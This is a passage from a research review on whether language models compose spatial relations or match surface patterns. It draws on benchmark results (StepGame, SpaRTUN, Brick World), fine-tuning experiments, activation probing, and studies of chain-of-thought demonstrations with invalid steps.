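In 2026 Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models, from large commercial ones to small open ones, on nine formal systems of spatial and temporal relations. Of the 1,806 questions, 1,602 were about composition, which means combining relations. A typical composition question gives the relation of x to y and of y to z and asks for every possible relation between x and z. If x is west of y and y is east of z, x may be west of z, east of it or in the same place. In StepGame, where all steps are equal, only the last would be possible. All the models did better than guessing, but none got everything right. The simplest system, which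 only orders points, was the easiest, and one with 22 relations between regions was the hardest.

A longer version of their benchmark asks the same questions with the relation names as words, symbols or invented words. This changes the notation of the question rather than of the steps that the model writes. The 14,372 questions were too expensive to run on every model. Only o1 was tested on the full set, so the results cannot show which models are most sensitive to the change.

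Longer chains remain a problem. McPheat, Kaur and Blackwell (2025) built *DecompSR*, a set of more than five million StepGame-style questions with chains of up to 100 steps. They checked the answers with a solver and varied depth, wording, sentence order and vocabulary separately. The models they tested handled new wording well but did badly with greater depth and unfamiliar terms. Accuracy fell with depth even when a solver did the deduction, because a longer story gives the model more sentences to mistranslate.

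Notation hardly matters when the model can't do the task. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes a small model that scored 14.2 percent on StepGame, where guessing scores 11.1. Further training on single-step questions about compass directions left its score between 12.7 and 14.9 percent. Training on a table of how pairs of relations combine raised it to 18.4.

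None of these studies compares CoT, LR and CoS on a model with its reasoning turned on. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published StepGame or SpaRTUN score for any of the year's leading reasoning models at full effort. Ariel and colleagues found that the most accurate of their 36 models gained only 2.7 points from a CoT prompt. This suggests that the differences between notations would be small, but their test did not use spatial stories. A small experiment could give a first answer by running Qwen3 on the corrected StepGame questions with reasoning on and off, each time with no rationale, with CoT and with CoS.

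## Do the models reason or match patterns?

A model that answers 60 percent of StepGame's ten-relation stories correctly may be combining the stated relations and making occasional mistakes, or it may be choosing answers that usually go with certain names, words and sentence shapes. The second method works as long as a new story resembles the ones the model learned from. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by changing a story without changing its spatial facts, by controlling which examples the model learns from, or by looking at what happens inside it.

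### What each hypothesis predicts

| Change | If the model composes relations | If the model matches patterns |
|---|---|---|
| New names for the objects | Accuracy hardly moves | Accuracy falls if the old names gave a clue |
| New wording or notation | Accuracy hardly moves, provided the model can read it | Accuracy falls, most of all with unfamiliar terms |
| The question reversed | The model reverses its answer | The two answers often conflict |
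| More hops | Accuracy falls slowly, as small errors build up | Accuracy falls sharply once stories outgrow the familiar ones |

Both kinds of model do worse on longer chains, so the last row needs a calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. A model that composes relations and gets one step in twenty wrong should therefore fall to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent accuracy over ten hops.

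GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 99 percent on one-relation stories to 58 percent on ten-relation ones, which is more than its 1 percent error rate on single relations would produce by compounding. A model that got 95 percent of steps right would score about 60 percent on questions that took ten steps, but most questions about a ten-relation story need far fewer. Averaged over all the pairs of objects in such a story, 95 percent accuracy per step gives a score of 82 percent, and 99 percent gives 96 percent. A score of 58 percent would require GPT-5.1 to get only about 86 percent of its steps right.

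Llama-3.1-70B drops even sooner, from 93 percent on one-relation stories to 62 percent on two-relation ones. A two-relation story has three objects, and a single sentence gives the answer for two of the three possible pairs. If the model made errors at the one-relation rate on each step, it would still score about 91 percent. A model that got 93 percent of the one-hop questions right and failed every two-hop question would score 62 percent.

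These drops are too large to be errors in reading single relations, but depth curves alone can't show whether the models compose relations. In a longer story the model also has to find the next relevant sentence and keep track of its progress, so each step may be harder than a one-relation question.

### Renaming the bricks

Two Brick World settings test whether renaming the bricks affects accuracy. Both give the sentences in random order, but only one has letters that run alphabetically up the stack. The stated relations determine the order of the bricks whatever the letters are, so a model that composes those relations should score about the same in both settings. With random letters, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 32 points without demonstrations, 29 points with CoT and 26 points with CoS. The differences between these three drops could be due to chance, so symbols raised accuracy without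 making the model much less dependent on the names.

Sentence order was another clue, and GPT-3.5's CoS score fell sharply only when both clues were removed. Even then, it solved 70 percent of the problems. The answer is an ordered list of bricks, which a model would almost never guess correctly, so GPT-3.5 must have linked the stated relations to solve many of them. The results fit a model that can follow a chain of relations but also takes a shortcut when there is one.

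### Checking an answer against its evidence

The trust score that Rajpal and colleagues use when switching between text and grids includes three checks relevant to these predictions. If a model places T above Q in the worked story and cites all three sentences, it should give the same answer from those sentences alone (sufficiency), answer "don't know" without them (necessity), and answer "below" when asked where Q is relative to T (reversal).

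A model that composes relations should pass all three checks nearly every time. The researchers compared how models did on each check with whether their original answer was correct. In the table, +1 would mean that passing a check always goes with a correct answer, and 0 would mean no connection.

| Check | StepGame, Qwen3-32B | StepGame, Llama-3.1-70B | StepGame, GPT-5.1 | SpaRTUN, Qwen3-32B | SpaRTUN, Llama-3.1-70B | SpaRTUN, GPT-5.1 |
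|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | +0.59 | +0.35 | +0.57 | +0.09 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Necessity | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reversal | +0.41 | +0.12 | +0.42 | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.08 |

Suppose, for example, that half of Qwen3-32B's StepGame answers passed the reversal check. A correlation of 0.41 would then mean that it was right on about 83 percent of the answers that passed and 44 percent of those that failed. A contradiction is therefore a good sign that the model has gone wrong on StepGame, as we'd expect if it composes some of its answers and reaches others in a less reliable way. However, the prediction is about how often a model passes, which a correlation doesn't measure.

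Sufficiency has the strongest correlations, but story length may inflate them. In a one-relation story, the cited sentence is often the whole story, so the model passes almost automatically, and one-relation questions are also the easiest. In the tuning data, Qwen3-32B was much less likely to pass when it cited many sentences (a correlation of −0.63).

The necessity results are harder to interpret. Rajpal and colleagues welcome the negative correlations on SpaRTUN because they think an answer is less trustworthy if the model can still give one without the evidence it cited. But by their definition, a model passes the necessity test by answering "don't know", so the negative correlations mean that models were right slightly more often when they kept answering. The remaining sentences may still have supported the answer, or the model may have cited the wrong ones.

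The reversal check also works less well on SpaRTUN. Many SpaRTUN questions are yes/no, and reversing those means negating the relation, so the check tests both whether a model understands the scene and whether it handles "not".

### Teaching a small model compass directions

The full training data for GPT-5.1 is not public. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* avoids this problem by controlling what a model is fine-tuned on. The researchers used the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and generated 5,760 questions from six templates. In one template, someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must give the direction of the lake (west). In another, the person walks south along the east shore of an island, and the model must give the direction of the sea (east).

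Before training, the model got 4.4 percent right, below the 12.5 percent that guessing would give. In 72 percent of its wrong answers, it repeated a direction from the question. After training on 78 percent of the questions, it scored 100 percent. The researchers then kept particular parts of the data out of training and tested the model on them.

| Left out of training | Accuracy on the part left out (%) |
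|---|---|
| The verbs "unicycling" and "perambulating" | 100.0 |
| Questions about "she" | 100.0 |
| The template about a road | 100.0 |
| All questions with one particular answer, such as north | 93.9 |
| Every template except the basic one about a lake | 58.7 |
| The directions north-east and south-west | 33.3 |

The model trained only on lakes was almost perfect on parks and roads but got every island question wrong, always giving the opposite of the correct direction. It had apparently learned to name the opposite of the second direction in the question, which is correct only when the object asked about is on the inside of the path.

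A later version, trained on much more varied wording, made only five errors in 5,760 questions. All five were on questions about someone unicycling south-east along the south-west side of a road. How a person travels doesn't affect where the road is, so the verb should make no difference to a model that works out the geometry.

Training on the single-step compass questions did not improve the model's score on StepGame, which tests composition, but training on a table of how pairs of relations combine raised it from 14.2 to 18.4 percent. If the model guesses whenever it cannot solve a question, it solved about 3 percent of the questions before training and 8 percent after. The gain is small, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once, so some of it could be luck.

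The researchers conclude that small models rely entirely on matching sentence patterns. The StepGame scores don't quite establish this, because the model may have failed to understand StepGame's clock faces and other unfamiliar phrasing before it had any spatial relations to combine. They leave open whether larger models have a real spatial representation.

### Looking inside the model

If a model composes relations, its internal state should partly correspond to where the objects are. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single token, so they could not write out intermediate steps. In one task, they are given a chain of three to ten relations in three dimensions and must identify how its two ends relate. In another, they are given a series of moves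 and must identify the final position. In a third, they are given a series of turns and must identify which way someone is facing.

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict a fact, such as one object's offset from another, from the activations of one layer. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

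For the chains of relations, the best R² was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 for Llama-3-8B, both trained to follow instructions. The values peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the last ones, which produce the answer. For the final position after a series of moves, the results table gives 0.40 for Qwen, but the text gives about 0.25. For the direction someone is facing, R² was about zero, and the models scored close to chance.

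A probe can read information that the model does not use. For example, Llama-3-8B answered only 8 of the 200 English questions about chains correctly, although its probe did slightly better than Qwen's. The single-token answer format may explain Llama's low score. To test whether Qwen uses the information, An and colleagues replaced the activations in its middle layers with activations from a different set of moves. Qwen's answers shifted towards the positions in the other set, so it relies on this information to some extent.

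Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, ran a similar test on models trained on both text and images. They found the direction in the activations that separates text from images and removed it while the models answered questions in text alone. Chameleon-7B lost 27.6 points on a navigation task but gained 5.6 on true/false logic. LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lost 2 points on navigation from the same removal. In two other models, probes could read spatial information from one set of layers, but removing it did not harm spatial tasks in particular.

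An and colleagues also split the activations into simpler features and found that only 12 to 18 percent of the spatial features overlapped between tasks. A single internal map that served every task would produce more overlap. When Qwen failed on a chain of relations, it often kept one axis and lost the other, such as by answering "above" instead of "upper left". Accuracy also dipped at intermediate chain lengths and then recovered, which the researchers take as a sign that the model falls back on rough heuristics. With about 25 questions at each of the eight lengths, the standard error is about ten points, so the dips may be noise.

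### Demonstrations with wrong steps

Most comparisons of CoT, LR and CoS put solved examples in the prompt. If a model learns how to reason from those examples, examples with bad reasoning should make its answers much less accurate. Two studies tested this in 2022, mainly on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the rationales in the prompt so that the steps no longer led to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The rewritten rationale subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, then subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere in the problem to reach the correct answer, 39. The model, text-davinci-002, scored 15.4 percent without rationales, 48.5 percent with correct ones and 39.5 percent with invalid ones. Even with invalid rationales in the prompt, the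 model's own steps were almost always sound when its answer was right.

The researchers say that invalid steps kept over 80 percent of CoT's performance, but the steps kept only 73 percent of CoT's gain over the score without rationales. The loss is also very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 800 questions, 134 were answered correctly only with correct rationales and 62 only with invalid ones, a difference of 5.1 standard errors by the paired test.

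Shuffling the order of the steps lowered accuracy much more, to 23.1 percent, and using numbers and subjects unrelated to the question lowered it to 11.0 percent. In the Brick World prompts, one CoT demonstration gives a wrong answer and several state the whole stack before the links that establish it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the order of the steps matters more than the mistakes.

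Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed one part of the demonstrations at a time. The table gives the accuracy of PaLM-62B, a Google model, on GSM8K.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No rationale | 10.1 |
| Ordinary CoT | 27.4 |
| Numbers replaced by Greek letters | 25.7 |
| Wrong equations | 24.4 |
| Words without the equations | 21.5 |
| Equations without the words | 10.0 |

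Equations alone did not help, but this result may not apply to condensed symbols, because "5 + (2 * 2) = 9" leaves out the toys and the people, whereas E//A still names both bricks. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also shortened the rationales by more than 20 percent without losing accuracy, which suggests that some of the words are unnecessary. However, wrong steps sometimes lowered accuracy. On questions about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, it fell from 93.7 to 46.0 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

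Later work has mostly confirmed that a few bad examples do little harm. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found the same on harder and more varied tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that noise in the examples rarely hurt the Qwen2.5 models, and hurt the largest least, probably because the models ignore the examples. However, in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), false rationales made almost no difference with four or five examples, but with 40 they halved accuracy on two of the tasks.

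Correct examples can also mislead models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was given an example and a new question that both contained the phrase "digits 1–8". The model copied the example's method of splitting the digits into two groups, although the new question was about divisibility by 22 and needed a different method. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that performance dropped sharply when only the inputs of the examples were changed and every answer was still valid. In both cases, the models seem to match surface features.

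Demonstrations are only a few pages of text, so researchers have also trained models on bad steps. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), training on 25,778 incorrect solutions produced most of the improvement that training on 22,222 correct ones did. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained on corrupted steps outperformed those trained on correct ones. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating a model's steps as thoughts, reports that accuracy was high when every training problem was paired with another problem's steps, and dipped only when the training data mixed matching and mismatched steps.

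*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) qualifies this with school maths problems of varying length. Models trained on steps from other problems could still find correct answers, but they fell sharply behind models trained on the correct steps as the number of operations grew. The content of the steps therefore seems to matter most when a problem has many parts to combine, which is also where the spatial models struggle.

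### A matter of degree

A solver also matches patterns. It finds the position of T by searching for facts that fit a rule. We call this reasoning because the rule contains variables, so it works for any names, in any order and for chains of any length. On this view, the useful question about a language model is how general its patterns are, and the answer can differ between, for example, new names and longer chains.

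The evidence suggests that the models do more than match surface patterns but don't reason robustly. The small Gemma model generalized perfectly to new pronouns and almost perfectly to new verbs, but failed on unseen directions. GPT-3.5 could follow a chain of bricks labeled with random letters, though much less often than when the letters were in alphabetical order. The models that McPheat and colleagues tested could handle new wording but not greater depth or unfamiliar terms. An and colleagues also place current models between shallow pattern matching and robust spatial cognition.

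If reasoning means following a general procedure, one can object that a collection of narrow rules is still pattern matching, however many rules there are. The small overlap between the features for different spatial tasks supports this objection. However, Qwen's answers changed with the positions that An and colleagues inserted, which would not happen if the model responded only to the wording of a question. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "reasoning", but it also matters in practice, because narrow rules can fail without warning on a story slightly outside their range.

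### What a gain from symbols can show

A gain from symbols is evidence that a model doesn't compose relations independently of notation. So is the drop of about 30 points in GPT-4o-mini's scores on one benchmark when p1 and p2 replaced meaningful predicate names. But depending on notation doesn't rule out reasoning, since people can reason and still do arithmetic worse in Roman numerals. A model has to read back the steps it writes, so clearer notation could help it compose relations, but it could also make the text easier to continue by matching patterns.

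A model that reaches the right answer through valid steps on problems without a shortcut, as GPT-3.5 did with CoS, can compose relations at least some of the time. Failing with another prompt doesn't show that it lacks this ability. For the same reason, Qwen3-32B's worse results with CoS on SpaRTUN are weak evidence about whether it reasons.

How a gain changes with depth would be more informative than its size. Suppose symbols raise a model's accuracy from 95 to 97 percent per step. The gain would be 2 points on one-hop questions and 14 points on ten-hop questions, where accuracy would rise from 60 to 74 percent. If symbols only help the model answer in the expected format, the gain should stay about the same or shrink with depth. The largest published gains from symbols can't show which of these happened, because Hu and colleagues average their Brick World scores over stacks of different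 heights.
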